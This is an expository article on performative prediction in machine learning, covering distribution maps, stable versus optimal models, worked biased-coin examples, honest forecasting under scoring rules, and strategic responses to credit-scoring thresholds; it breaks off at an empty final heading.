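# Performative stability and performative optimality in machine learning

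## How a deployed model changes its own data

Performative prediction is the area of machine learning theory that studies predictive models whose use changes the data they are later judged by. For example, a credit score affects the interest rate a borrower pays, and a traffic forecast sends drivers down another road. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021; first appeared in 2020) formalized the subject and proposed two definitions of a good model. A stable model has the lowest loss on the data that results from its own use. An optimal model has the lowest loss when every model is evaluated on the data that results from that model's use. Both definitions modify the standard account of learning by dropping its assumption that the model does not affect the data.

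### The assumption of a fixed distribution

Supervised learning builds a predictive model from examples that pair features x with an outcome y. For a bank, the features might be an applicant's income and number of open credit lines, and the outcome whether the applicant defaulted. A model f_θ turns features into a prediction using its parameters θ, a list of numbers. A loss function ℓ(z; θ) scores the model on one example z = (x, y), with higher scores for worse predictions. Under squared error, a common choice, a model that gives a borrower a default risk of 0.3 has a loss of (1 − 0.3)² = 0.49 if the borrower defaults (y = 1) and 0.3² = 0.09 if the borrower repays (y = 0).

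The learner wants a low loss on new people. The theory therefore treats all examples, past and future, as draws from one probability distribution D, and the learner looks for the θ with the lowest expected loss on D. Statisticians call the expected loss the risk, and they call this search risk minimization. It makes sense only if D does not change. Perdomo Silva's doctoral thesis, *Performative Prediction* (2023), points out that a doctor who acts effectively on a predicted illness breaks the assumption that justified the predictor.

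The founding paper gives the example of a bank whose model predicts that an applicant has an elevated risk of default. The bank responds with a high interest rate, which makes the loan harder to repay. The applicant is now more likely to default than people with the same features were in the bank's old records, so a prediction that fitted those records is too low. In *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) suggest that the bank could perhaps fix this by predicting default risk conditional on the interest rate. They think a second problem is harder to fix. Applicants who learn that a model exists may change their payment patterns to get a better prediction, and the correlations in the old records then stop holding.

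A deployed model can make the outcome it predicts less likely or more likely. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) compares two hospital models. A high predicted risk of readmission can prompt follow-up care that prevents the readmission. A high predicted risk of death can lead clinicians to withdraw life-saving treatment, which may bring the death about. A model may also have no effect on the outcome. Perdomo Silva used more than a decade of data to study a system that scores Wisconsin pupils on their risk of not graduating on time. The scores were highly accurate, but he found no evidence that they raised graduation rates.

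### The distribution map

Perdomo and colleagues replace the single distribution D with a distribution map, a function that takes parameters θ to D(θ), the distribution of features and outcomes that results from deploying the model with those parameters. In causal inference terms, D(θ) is the distribution an experimenter would observe after setting the parameters to θ by intervention. Ordinary supervised learning is the case where D(θ) is the same for all θ.

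The map does not specify how a model changes the data. A model may change the features, as when borrowers rearrange their finances, or the outcomes, as when the interest rate pushes them into default, or both. Perdomo Silva gives the example of forecasting tomorrow's oil price. If the forecast uses only today's temperature, traders who act on it can change the price but not the temperature. If it also uses an index of consumer demand, which depends on prices, the features change too.

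This general definition relies on strong idealizations. It assumes that deploying a given model always produces the same data distribution, regardless of when it is deployed or which model came before. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that this presupposes a population that has finished adjusting, after an unspecified time. Drivers may settle within hours of a change in route advice, while loan applicants can take years to work out how a scoring model treats them. Gavin Brown and colleagues have studied a variant with memory, in which the new distribution depends on both the deployed model and the previous distribution. In the basic map, the data change only when the model does, so it cannot account for a recession that raises defaults. It also lets the data depend on the model's exact parameters, which banks seldom publish. People more plausibly react to the predictions they receive or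 to a rough impression of how the model behaves.

The learner does not know the map from θ to D(θ). Deploying θ produces samples from D(θ) but gives no direct information about the data any other model would produce. An institution could in principle estimate the map by deploying many models and recording the data that follow each one, but this would be slow, expensive and in some settings unethical, and Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no work that has done it. Most experiments use a real data set and assume how the population reacts to the model. The field's theorems therefore assume that the map has certain properties, and there is little direct evidence on which real populations satisfy those assumptions.

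### Two ways of measuring risk

Once the data depend on the model, the phrase "expected loss" needs two entries: the model that brought about the data, and the model that the learner is scoring. Perdomo and colleagues define the decoupled performative risk as

DPR(θ, φ) = E[ℓ(z; φ)], where z comes from D(θ).

This is the expected loss of model φ on the data brought about by model θ. The performative risk is the case in which the two are the same model,

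PR(θ) = DPR(θ, θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], where z comes from D(θ).

A toy example from the same paper shows how they differ. A model predicts tosses of biased coins, each with a feature x equal to 1 or −1. It gives the probability of heads as ½ + θx, while the true probability is ½ + μx + εθx. Here μ is the coin's bias without the model's influence, and ε is how strongly the prediction shifts the true probability. With squared error, the decoupled risk is DPR(θ, φ) = ¼ + φ² − 2φ(μ + εθ). Setting μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2 gives the following values.

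| Deployed model | Loss of θ = 0 | Loss of θ = 0.2 | Loss of θ = 0.24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0 | 0.2500 | 0.2100 | 0.2116 |
| θ = 0.2 | 0.2500 | 0.1940 | 0.1924 |
| θ = 0.24 | 0.2500 | 0.1908 | 0.1886 |

The performative risks lie on the diagonal. When the deployed model is θ = 0, which gives every coin even odds, the best fit to the data is θ = 0.2. Once θ = 0.2 is deployed, coins with x = 1 land heads 74% of the time, although the model gives them a 70% chance. The model θ = 0.24 fits this new data better, with a loss of 0.1924 against 0.1940 for θ = 0.2. But deploying θ = 0.24 changes the coins again, and its loss on the resulting data is 0.1886.

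A learner who has deployed θ = 0.2 can estimate everything in the second row from its own records, since any model can be scored on data already collected. The bottom right entry stays out of reach until the learner deploys θ = 0.24. (A bank may not even see its whole row, because it learns about repayment only for the loans it granted.)

A model can lower its loss by changing the data it predicts, which is why the subject bears on manipulation. The overview *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) splits the performative risk of a new model into its loss on current data and the further change in loss from shifting the data. Lowering the first is called learning, and lowering the second is called steering. In the coin example, moving from θ = 0.2 to θ = 0.24 lowers the loss by about 0.0054. Of this, 0.0016 comes from fitting the existing coins better and 0.0038 from pushing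 the coins further from even odds, which makes them easier to predict.

### How strongly the data react, and how sharply the loss curves

Nothing useful can be proved if D(θ) is arbitrary, so most results in the field assume limits on how fast the data can change with the model and on the shape of the loss.

The limit on the data uses the earth mover's distance, also known as the Wasserstein-1 distance and written W₁. Picture two distributions as two heaps of earth. The distance is the least work needed to reshape one heap into the other, where work is the amount of earth times how far it travels. If one borrower in ten raises a feature by 2 units and nobody else changes, the distance is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. A distribution map is ε-sensitive if, for every pair of models,

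W₁(D(θ), D(φ)) ≤ ε‖θ − φ‖,

where ‖θ − φ‖ is the ordinary straight-line distance between the parameters. The sensitivity ε caps how far the data move per unit of change in the model. In the coin example, going from θ = 0 to θ = 0.2 flips the result of 4 coins in every 100, and a flip is a move of length 1 (from 0 to 1 or back). The distance is 0.04, and dividing by 0.2 gives a sensitivity of 0.2, which is the ε in the formula for the coins.

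Perdomo Silva works out a less artificial case, in which trading pulls the oil price part of the way towards the forecast. If it closes a tenth of the gap, a price that would have been 80 becomes 81 after a forecast of 90. If the length of the feature vector never exceeds 5, the sensitivity is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. But if a tiny change in θ makes a fixed share of the population switch abruptly, no finite ε may satisfy the condition.

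A loss is γ-strongly convex if, as a function of the parameters, it lies above each of its tangents by at least γ/2 times the squared distance from the point where the tangent touches. Squared error on the coins has γ = 2, so a θ that is 0.1 away from the best fit has a loss at least 0.01 higher. With γ = 0, the loss is only convex and may be a straight line or have a flat bottom. If the bottom is flat, a slight change in the data can move the best-fitting parameters a long way.

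Joint smoothness puts an upper limit on how fast the gradient, the slope of the loss as the parameters vary, can change. A loss is β-jointly smooth if its gradient changes by at most β per unit of change in the parameters and by at most β per unit of change in the data. For the coins, changing one outcome from tails to heads changes the slope by 2, and β = 2.

These quantities combine into a single number. Suppose the deployed parameters change by an amount d.

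- The data move by at most εd, by sensitivity.
- The gradient of the expected loss then moves by at most βεd, by smoothness.
- The best-fitting parameters move by at most βεd/γ, because the steeper the curvature, the less a given push on the gradient shifts the minimum.

So a change of d in the deployed model becomes a change of at most ρd in the next one, with ρ = εβ/γ. The letter ρ comes from *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026), which writes the same ratio in other symbols. In the coin example, ρ = 0.2 × 2/2 = 0.2. A learner who starts at θ = 0 and keeps refitting gets 0.2, then 0.24, then 0.248, and each step is a fifth of the one before. Plain retraining is guaranteed to converge this way whenever ρ is below 1. The ratio is also more informative than ε alone, because the size of ε depends on the units of the features and parameters, which cancel in ρ.

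The requirement that ρ be below 1 can be hard to meet. Perdomo and colleagues built a credit-scoring simulator from 18,357 loan records, in which borrowers shift some of their features by ε times the weight the model puts on them. The loss there has γ of about 0.054 and β of at least 2, so ρ is below 1 only if ε is less than about 0.027. Only one value in their retraining experiments, ε = 0.01, met this condition. At that value, a borrower shifts a feature with a weight of 1 by a hundredth of a standard deviation. Because the condition is a worst-case one, retraining can converge without it, but the proof covers only very mild reactions in this simulator.

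### Where the theory came from

Social scientists worried about self-defeating forecasts long before machine learning. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, traces the question to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasting was generally impossible because people react to published forecasts. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, answered that if the outcome depends continuously on the forecast, there must be a forecast that comes true after publication, but they did not show how to find it. The word "performative" comes from the philosophy of language, where it describes utterances that carry out the act they name, such as "I apologize".

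The 2020 framework also draws heavily on strategic classification, the study of people who alter their features to get a better result from a classifier, and includes it as a special case. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that it adds to the economists' version by making separate predictions about individuals, using a model that may be too simple to fit the population perfectly, and letting features as well as outcomes react. The imperfect fit allows a stable model to fall short of an optimal one.

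The literature has grown quickly since 2020. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe half a decade of new solution concepts and extensions, and links to neighbouring fields such as fairness and adversarial attacks. Fybish and Susnjak searched three databases in May 2025, found 724 results and kept 84 for their review. According to *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026), most researchers in that time have pursued stability, and only a few have tried to find optimal models, which requires much stricter conditions.

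## Two definitions of a good model

The decoupled performative risk DPR(θ, φ), the expected loss of model φ on the data that model θ brings about, is enough to state both definitions exactly. A model θ_PS is performatively stable if it minimizes DPR(θ_PS, φ) over all models φ:

DPR(θ_PS, θ_PS) ≤ DPR(θ_PS, φ) for every φ.

A model θ_PO is performatively optimal if it minimizes DPR(θ, θ), which is the performative risk, over all models θ:

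DPR(θ_PO, θ_PO) ≤ DPR(θ, θ) for every θ.

Under the definition of stability, all candidate models are evaluated on the same data, and θ_PS has to fit those data at least as well as any other model does. Optimality differs in that each candidate is evaluated on the data that its own deployment would produce.

Perdomo and colleagues describe a stable model as a fixed point of risk minimization. If a learner deploys it, collects new data and fits the best model to them, the result is the same model. An optimal model never has a higher performative risk than a stable one, because it minimizes that risk over all candidate models, including the stable ones. If deployment does not affect the data, both definitions reduce to ordinary supervised learning. Otherwise, neither property implies the other.

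A learner can check stability with a single deployment. In the test Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe, the learner collects data under the current model, fits the best model to those data, and sees whether it has a lower loss on them than the deployed one. Optimality has no such test, because data from one deployment generally don't show how a different model would perform after its own deployment. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers because the learner's data contain no evidence against the model, even though another model may have a lower performative risk.

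### Both models for the biased coin

The biased coin example of Perdomo and colleagues can be solved completely. A coin with feature X, either 1 or −1, lands heads (Y = 1) with probability ½ + μX + εθX, and the model estimates this probability as ½ + θX. The paper takes μ between 0 and ½ and ε below ½ − μ, which keeps the true probability below 1 for every θ up to 1.

The decoupled risk comes from expanding the squared error (Y − ½ − φX)². The term (Y − ½)² is always ¼, φ²X² is always φ², and the average of (Y − ½)X is μ + εθ, so

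DPR(θ, φ) = ¼ + φ² − 2φ(μ + εθ).

For the stable model, hold the data fixed and minimize over φ. The slope is 2φ − 2(μ + εθ), which is zero at φ = μ + εθ. Stability requires this best fit to be the deployed model itself, so θ = μ + εθ, and therefore

θ_PS = μ/(1 − ε).

For the optimal model, set φ = θ before minimizing. The performative risk is then

PR(θ) = ¼ + (1 − 2ε)θ² − 2μθ,

with slope 2(1 − 2ε)θ − 2μ, which is zero at

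θ_PO = μ/(1 − 2ε).

The limit on ε keeps 1 − 2ε positive, so this point is a minimum. The two calculations use the same formula and the same two steps, but in a different order.

The table gives the results for μ = 0.2. The coins move towards the prediction when ε = 0.2 and away from it when ε = −0.2.

| Effect of the prediction | Model | θ | Predicted chance of heads, X = 1 | Actual frequency, X = 1 | Performative risk |
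|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.2 | stable | 0.250 | 75.0% | 75.0% | 0.1875 |
| ε = 0.2 | optimal | 0.333 | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1833 |
| ε = −0.2 | stable | 0.167 | 66.7% | 66.7% | 0.2222 |
| ε = −0.2 | optimal | 0.143 | 64.3% | 67.1% | 0.2214 |

In both cases the stable model's prediction comes true exactly and the optimal model's does not, yet the optimal model has the lower loss. A formula from *Introduction to Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner and Zrnic, 2024) shows how this can happen. It splits the performative risk into two terms. The first is the amount by which the model's loss exceeds that of the best fit to the data it brings about, which is zero for a stable model. The second is the loss of that best fit, which measures how easy the data are to predict. For the coin, these are (θ − μ − εθ)² and ¼ − (μ + εθ)². With ε = 0.2, the stable model's risk is 0 + 0.1875 and the optimal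 model's is 0.0044 + 0.1789. The optimal model's prediction is almost 7 percentage points too high, but the high prediction makes the coins more lopsided and so easier to predict, which lowers the second term by more than the error adds to the first.

When predictions are self-defeating, the optimal model understates for the same reason. With ε = −0.2, a prediction closer to even odds leaves the coins further from even odds, so the optimal model predicts 64.3% for an event that then happens 67.1% of the time. In general, its prediction for X = 1 exceeds the event's frequency by με/(1 − 2ε), which has the same sign as ε. As ε approaches 0.3, the top of its allowed range when μ = 0.2, the optimal prediction approaches 100%, while the frequency approaches only 85%. The stable prediction approaches 78.6%, which matches the event's frequency under the stable model.

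Stability and optimality can differ even when the model class contains the exact probabilities, as it does here, because the outcome is random. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, even an exactly right forecast has an average squared error of 0.1875, and the only way to reduce that error is to change the coin's probability of heads. In the older economic argument, the outcome is a fixed function of the forecast, so a forecast that comes true has no error and no other forecast can beat it.

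The data a learner collects after deploying one of the two models is misleading about how the other would perform if deployed. The next table shows how both models score on the data that results from deploying each one, for ε = 0.2.

| Deployed model | Loss of θ = 0.25 (stable) | Loss of θ = 0.333 (optimal) |
|---|---|---|
| θ = 0.25 | 0.1875 | 0.1944 |
| θ = 0.333 | 0.1792 | 0.1833 |

The stable model looks better than the optimal one on data collected under either model. A learner who switched from the optimal model to the stable one for this reason would end up with a loss of 0.1875 instead of 0.1833, because deploying the stable model changes the data. Retraining therefore moves away from the optimum even if it starts there.

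### Learning and steering in the gradient

The split between learning and steering goes back to *Performative Power* (2022), where the term for training on data from a previous model is ex-ante optimization, and the term for minimizing the performative risk directly is ex-post optimization. For very small changes to a model, the split becomes a sum of two slopes. The parameters θ enter PR(θ) = DPR(θ, θ) twice, once through the data and once through the loss, so the gradient is

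∇PR(θ) = (gradient of DPR(θ, φ) in φ) + (gradient of DPR(θ, φ) in θ), both taken at φ = θ.

The gradient in φ is the learning part: it gives the change in loss if the model changes and the data stay put. The gradient in θ is the steering part: it gives the change in loss if the data shift and the model being scored stays put. For the coin,

learning part = 2θ − 2(μ + εθ), and steering part = −2εθ.

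With μ = ε = 0.2, the stable model is θ = 0.25, where the learning part is 0 and the steering part is −0.1. At the optimal model, θ = 0.333, the two parts are 0.133 and −0.133, so they cancel.

To see where the −0.1 comes from, suppose the learner raises θ from 0.25 to 0.26. Among coins with X = 1, the chance of heads rises by 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002, so 2 coins in every 1,000 now land heads instead of tails. With a prediction of 0.75, the loss is 0.5625 for tails and 0.0625 for heads, so the loss on each of these coins falls by 0.5. The average loss therefore falls by 0.001, which is 0.1 per unit of θ. By symmetry, the average loss falls by the same amount among coins with X = −1. The change in the prediction itself barely affects the loss at first, because the model already minimizes the loss on the current data. In the self-defeating case, the steering part at the stable point is +0.067, so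 the risk falls if the learner lowers θ.

*The Decoupled Risk Landscape in Performative Prediction* (Sanguino Bautiste, Kehrenberg et al., 2025) plots the decoupled risk as a surface over two axes, one for the model that makes the predictions and one for the model that the population has reacted to. Training moves the learner along the first axis, and deployment moves it along the second, back to the diagonal where the two models are the same. At a stable point, the slope along the training axis is zero. At an optimal point, the slopes along the two axes sum to zero. Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues prove that if the performative risk is strictly convex, a model is optimal exactly when the two slopes sum to zero. Without convexity, the sum can also be zero at a local minimum that isn't global, or at a maximum.

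Ordinary training uses the learning part and ignores the steering part, and the reason is what the learner knows. The learning part is the average gradient of the loss over the records the learner already has. Mendler-Dünner and Zrnic write the steering part as

E[ℓ(z; θ) ∇log p_θ(z)], where z comes from D(θ),

and p_θ(z) is the probability of example z under D(θ). This weights the loss on each example by how quickly the example becomes more common as θ changes. The learner can compute the losses, but the rates depend on the distribution map, which it does not know. Steering on purpose thus takes either a model of how the population reacts or a series of trial deployments.

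### What the coin shows about accuracy and honesty

"Accurate" can mean that predictions have a low average loss, or that they match the frequencies of the outcomes that follow. On a fixed distribution, minimizing squared error achieves both, since the prediction with the lowest expected loss is the true frequency. Loss functions with this property are called proper. Under performativity, the optimal model matches the frequencies less closely in exchange for a lower loss.

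Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, study the same conflict for an expert, human or machine, who reports probabilities and earns a score. The expert believes that after a report p the outcomes will have probabilities f(p). They call a report honest if p = f(p), meaning that it matches the expert's belief after accounting for the report's effect. A reader cannot draw useful conclusions from a report that may be far from f(p). Oesterheld and colleagues also show that stable reports are honest. The stable coin model meets this condition for both kinds of coin, and the optimal model fails it.

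Oesterheld and colleagues also show that no strictly proper scoring rule makes the honest report the best one in every case. For any such rule, and any report that gives no outcome a probability of 0 or 1, they construct a world in which that report is the only honest one but another report earns a higher expected score. This happens even when a change in the report p causes a smaller change in f(p).

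If f is drawn at random from a suitably smooth family, then with probability 1 no report inside the range is both honest and optimal. Oesterheld and colleagues split the gradient of the expected score into one term that contains f(p) − p and another that contains the derivative of f. An honest report makes the first term zero, but the second is zero only by coincidence, which in the coin example requires ε = 0 or an honest prediction of even odds.

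This evidence supports only the narrow claim that minimizing performative risk rewards predictions that differ from what then happens, and that stability removes this reward. A stable model can still influence outcomes. In the coin example, coins with X = 1 would land heads 70% of the time without any influence, but they do so 75% of the time under the stable model. The stable model's loss is only 0.0042 higher than the performatively optimal model's here, although Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) warn in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that stable solutions can be far from optimal. Calling the coin models honest or dishonest is an analogy, because a formula with one parameter has no beliefs to misreport.

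There can also be several honest predictions with very different consequences. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper that publishes the probability of a run on a bank, which readers use to decide whether to withdraw their money. In their formula the probability of a run after a forecast p is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9),

so forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% all come true. Under squared error, the forecasts of 10% and 90% have the same risk, 0.09, and neither the loss nor the definition of stability gives any reason to prefer the one under which the bank probably survives. The optimal forecast is a run with certainty. A run then follows 94.6% of the time, and the risk is 0.054. So optimality does choose among the possible futures, but it chooses by how predictable they are.

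In other cases, no forecast is stable. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) describes a stylized epidemic in which policy makers impose social distancing exactly when the forecast probability of many infections is above one half. Distancing prevents the infections, which are otherwise certain. A forecast above one half therefore makes the true probability 0, and any other forecast makes it 1, so no forecast matches the probability it produces. Under squared error, the optimal forecast is exactly 50%. It triggers no distancing, so the infections occur and the loss is 0.25.

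### Best only within a class

Perdomo and colleagues write that a performatively stable model's predictions are calibrated against the outcomes that follow from acting on them. Calibration means that, for example, the event happens in 75% of the cases where the model predicts 75%. The claim holds for the coin because the loss is proper and the model class contains the true probabilities, but stability requires neither condition.

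Which models are stable depends on the loss. If the learner scores the same coins by absolute error, |y − prediction|, the best prediction for any event more likely than not is 100%. With μ = ε = 0.2, the stable model predicts heads with certainty for X = 1, and heads comes up 80% of the time. In a more extreme case, based on a remark by Perdomo, the loss expresses a goal other than accuracy, such as ℓ = −y, which is lower when the outcome is higher, whatever the prediction. All models have the same loss on any fixed data set, so every model is stable, and only optimality takes into account which model raises the outcome most.

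The limits of the model class matter even with squared error. Suppose the feature x is 1 or 2 with equal probability. If the model gives even odds, coins with x = 1 land heads 70% of the time and coins with x = 2 land heads 60% of the time. Any other prediction shifts the true probability by a fifth of the prediction's distance from one half, in the same direction. The learner uses the same class as before, ½ + θx, so its prediction for x = 2 must be twice as far from one half as its prediction for x = 1. The only stable model in this class has θ = 0.1.

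| Feature | Prediction of the stable model | Actual frequency |
|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | 60% | 72% |
| x = 2 | 70% | 64% |

This model ranks the two kinds of coin in the wrong order, and neither prediction comes true. It is still stable because no other value of θ fits these data better. Fitting one slope can only make the errors cancel when weighted by x, and these errors, +12 and −6 percentage points, do. A learner that could fit a separate prediction for each value of x would have a different stable model, whose predictions of 75% and 62.5% both come true.

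Perdomo makes this dependence explicit by defining stability with respect to a benchmark class H. A predictor is stable if no model in H has a lower loss on the data that result from using the predictor. The predictor may be randomized and need not belong to H. The 60% and 70% predictions are stable with respect to straight lines through one half, but unstable with respect to any class containing a model that predicts 72% and 64%.

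His version also yields a link from calibration to stability, for binary outcomes and squared error, in settings where predictions change the outcomes and leave the features alone. Let p be the prediction and y − p its error. Suppose the errors average to zero when weighted by p − ½, and also when weighted by h(x) − ½ for every model h in H. This is a form of multicalibration, which asks predictions to be right on average under many different weightings of the population. On the data that p brings about, the loss of h exceeds the loss of p by the average of

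(p − h)² + 2(y − p)(p − h).

The second term averages to zero because p − h is the difference between the two weights, and (p − h)² is never negative. So no h in H can have a lower loss than p, and p is stable with respect to H. A richer class H requires the errors to average to zero under more weightings. If H is so rich that they average to zero under every weighting, the predictions must equal the actual frequencies.

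## How people respond to a model

Both definitions of a good model depend on a distribution map. In the coin example the map was given, but a bank or a school that wants to use the theory needs a reason to choose a particular map. It can model how each person reacts and add up the reactions, which economists call giving the map microfoundations. Or it can assume only some property of the whole map, such as a limit on its sensitivity, without modeling individuals.

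### Best response to a score

Most models of individual reactions come from strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a game between a Jury, which designs a classifier, and a Contestant, who can change their features at a cost. The Contestant plays a best response, which is the change that maximizes the benefit from the classifier minus the cost of changing. The Jury wants to classify people correctly by their original features, so every change counts as gaming rather than real improvement.

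Suppose a bank scores applicants by θ·x, the sum of their features x, each multiplied by its weight in θ, and a high score means a high predicted risk of default. An applicant who changes their features from x to x′ gains one unit for every point off the score and pays a cost that grows with the square of the change. The applicant's net benefit is

−θ·x′ − ‖x′ − x‖²/(2ε).

Its slope in x′ is −θ − (x′ − x)/ε, which is zero at

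x′ = x − εθ.

With ε = 0.1 and a weight of 2 on some feature, the applicant lowers that feature by their product, 0.2. This reduces the score by 0.4 and has a cost of 0.2 in the applicant's utility function. Perdomo and colleagues use this rule in their credit-scoring simulator.

The ε in the cost function is also the sensitivity of the resulting map. Under another model φ, the same applicant would end up at x − εφ, which is ε‖θ − φ‖ away from x − εθ. Everyone is displaced by the same amount in the same direction, so turning one distribution into the other takes at most ε‖θ − φ‖ of work. It can't take less, because the population's mean has to move that far. Sensitivity is therefore high when the cost of changing features is low.

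A map like this one, which shifts the whole population without changing its shape, is a location family. In a location family, each example z₀ from the original population becomes z₀ + Mθ, where M is a fixed matrix that sets how far each feature or outcome moves per unit of each parameter. A learner who knows M and the original data knows the whole map.

If all applicants lower a feature by the same amount, a linear model fitted by squared error can add a constant and recover the predictions it would have made without gaming. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, make this point and add that people may still spend a lot on changes that don't affect the predictions. Accuracy suffers when some people can change a feature more easily than others, because the same value can then belong to a good borrower or to someone skilled at gaming the model.

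### Best response to a threshold

Many institutions turn a score into a yes-or-no decision, which changes how people best respond. Suppose original credit scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, higher is now better, and a borrower with original score x repays with probability x/100. Raising the score does not change this probability. A loan is worth 10 units to an applicant, and each extra point costs 1 unit. If the bank accepts scores of 60 and above, only applicants between 50 and 60 change their scores, and they all move to exactly 60. A tenth of the population then has a score of 60, and nobody has a score between 50 and 60.

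*Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2021) proves that whenever people know the classifier perfectly and respond to it perfectly, the resulting distribution is either the original one or a discontinuous one. The result still holds if the cost of changing differs between people, or if people miss the best response by a little, because nobody would knowingly bear that cost and stop short of the threshold.

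Real data mostly lack such gaps. Jagadeesan and colleagues cite credit scores from 2003, when lenders commonly used a cutoff of 620 for prime-rate loans, and the distribution of scores looks continuous. This evidence is weaker than it looks, since lenders used different cutoffs and considered more than the score. Restaurant ratings on Yelp show no significant jump at the points where the site rounds to the next half star, although restaurants have a reason to post fake reviews. The exception is New York's high school exit exams, where scores did bunch just above the pass marks. Teachers, who knew the marks and controlled the grading, had raised pupils' scores, and the bunching disappeared after the state reformed grading in 2012. Perfect best response seems to fit people who know the rule exactly and have full control over the feature.

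The assumption also makes stability fragile. Suppose the bank in the example minimizes the share of applicants it misclassifies. If everyone responds perfectly, any threshold from 55 to 60 is stable, because nobody is in the gap and at least half of the crowd at the threshold would repay. No other threshold makes fewer errors on those data. Now suppose that a tenth of applicants, chosen at random, never change their scores.

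- At a threshold of 57, some of these applicants have scores between 50 and 57. They are more likely to repay than not, so the bank does better by lowering the threshold to 50.
- At a threshold of 50, the crowd on the line comes from original scores between 40 and 50, and only 45% of it would repay. The bank does better by moving the threshold just above the crowd.
- The crowd follows, and the bank raises the threshold again. At about 54.9, rejecting the crowd is no longer worth the good borrowers it turns away, so the bank goes back to 50 and the cycle restarts.

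Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that in one-dimensional problems of this kind, no threshold is even locally stable if some people, but not all, never respond. In the example, the map's sensitivity is limited, since the data move by at most about 0.2 in earth mover's distance per point of threshold. But a limit on sensitivity does not guarantee a stable model without a smooth loss, and the share of misclassified applicants is not smooth.

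Their last objection is about the optimal threshold. They measure social burden, the average cost that people who deserve acceptance would incur to reach the threshold, whether or not they would choose to do so. The table shows the example when everyone responds perfectly.

| Threshold | Lowest original score accepted | Misclassified | Social burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 26.00% | 4.2 |
| 55 | 45 | 25.25% | 5.5 |
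| 60 | 50 | 25.00% | 7.2 |

The optimal threshold is 60, which cancels the gaming exactly, but every borrower with an original score between 50 and 60 must then spend to get the acceptance that score already deserved. Jagadeesan and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, perfect best response leads to the highest optimal threshold, and so the highest burden, of any model in a broad class. The class contains all response models in which nobody spends more than acceptance is worth and nobody loses out when the threshold falls. If half of the applicants in the example never change their scores, the optimal threshold is 55. A bank that wrongly assumed perfect responses would set it at 60, misclassify 25.5% of applicants instead of 25.25%, and raise the burden from 5.5 to 7.2.

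Jagadeesan and colleagues acknowledge that this objection rests on a moral stance: among plausible models, a decision maker should not pick the one that burdens people the most. This stance is a reason for caution when a bank doesn't know how people respond, but evidence that they respond imperfectly has to come from data like the credit scores and restaurant ratings.

### Noisy response

Jagadeesan and colleagues propose noisy response instead. Each person perceives the classifier's parameters with a random error, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and plays a best response to what they perceive. For example, suppose three applicants each have an original score of 55 and the true threshold is 60. The first believes the threshold is 58, raises their score by 3 points, and is rejected. The second believes it is 63 and gets the loan by raising their score 8 points,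 when 5 would have been enough. The third believes it is 66, decides that a loan isn't worth an 11-point increase, and stays at 55.

People's errors in responding to a model may come from a secret rule, but also from poor understanding or imperfect control over their own features, so the errors can remain after a bank publishes its rule. Jagadeesan and colleagues model these errors by adding noise to the target people aim for. If they added it to the finished response instead, some people would go to more trouble than acceptance is worth to them.

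Averaging over many people smooths out the crowd at the threshold and the gap below it. A change in the parameters from θ to φ changes the probability of any event by at most ‖θ − φ‖/(2σ). With σ = 5, moving the threshold by one point changes no probability by more than 0.1. This smoothness guarantees that a locally stable classifier exists, meaning one that small adjustments do not improve on the data it produces, or at which the slope of the loss on those data is zero. The guarantee holds even if some people never respond, unlike under perfect best response. Local stability is weaker than full stability, because a quite different classifier may fit the same data better.

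Noisy response lowers the burden too. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that in one dimension, with a cost equal to the distance moved, the optimal threshold imposes strictly less burden under noisy response than under perfect best response. In their simulations with 100,000 people, both the optimal threshold and the burden fall as the noise level σ grows, and responses approach perfect best response as σ goes to zero.

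A decision maker could estimate σ by asking a sample of people what they believe about the classifier, without deploying anything new. But the guarantee for this approach is loose. With one feature, if the estimate is 10% too high, the theorem guarantees only that misclassification rises by at most about 46 percentage points. The actual increase may be far smaller.

### Assumptions about individuals and about the aggregate

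A microfoundation, which derives a distribution map from individual behaviour, is informative mainly because of the restrictions it places on that behaviour, such as perfect knowledge of the rule or a quadratic cost. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that some collection of individual response types can reproduce any given distribution map, provided that people's changes do not change the share of positive outcomes. The claim that a map comes from individual behaviour therefore rules out almost no maps by itself.

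Researchers can test those restrictions on individuals. They can pay randomly chosen people to change a feature and measure how far it moves, or check whether people cluster at a cutoff. If the restrictions hold, researchers can use them to predict the data that would result from deploying new models, which a search for an optimal model requires. If the restrictions are wrong, the predictions may be wrong for these untested models.

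An assumption about the aggregate response, such as ε-sensitivity, applies whether the data change because people game the model, because they really improve, or because the institution itself causes the change. Testing it requires data from several deployments, and anything else that changed between them would distort the comparison. One pair of models can refute a proposed limit on sensitivity, but no finite number of pairs can confirm it for all models. Such a limit doesn't specify which way the data will move, so it can help prove that retraining converges but isn't enough to find the optimal model.

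If nobody spends more on being accepted than acceptance is worth to them, only people close enough to some plausible threshold to cross it can affect the choice of classifier. Jagadeesan and colleagues show that the bound on the number of individual responses a learner has to observe is then proportional to the square of that group's share of the population. If the group is a fifth of the population, the bound is 25 times smaller than if it were everyone.

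### A field experiment in Kenya

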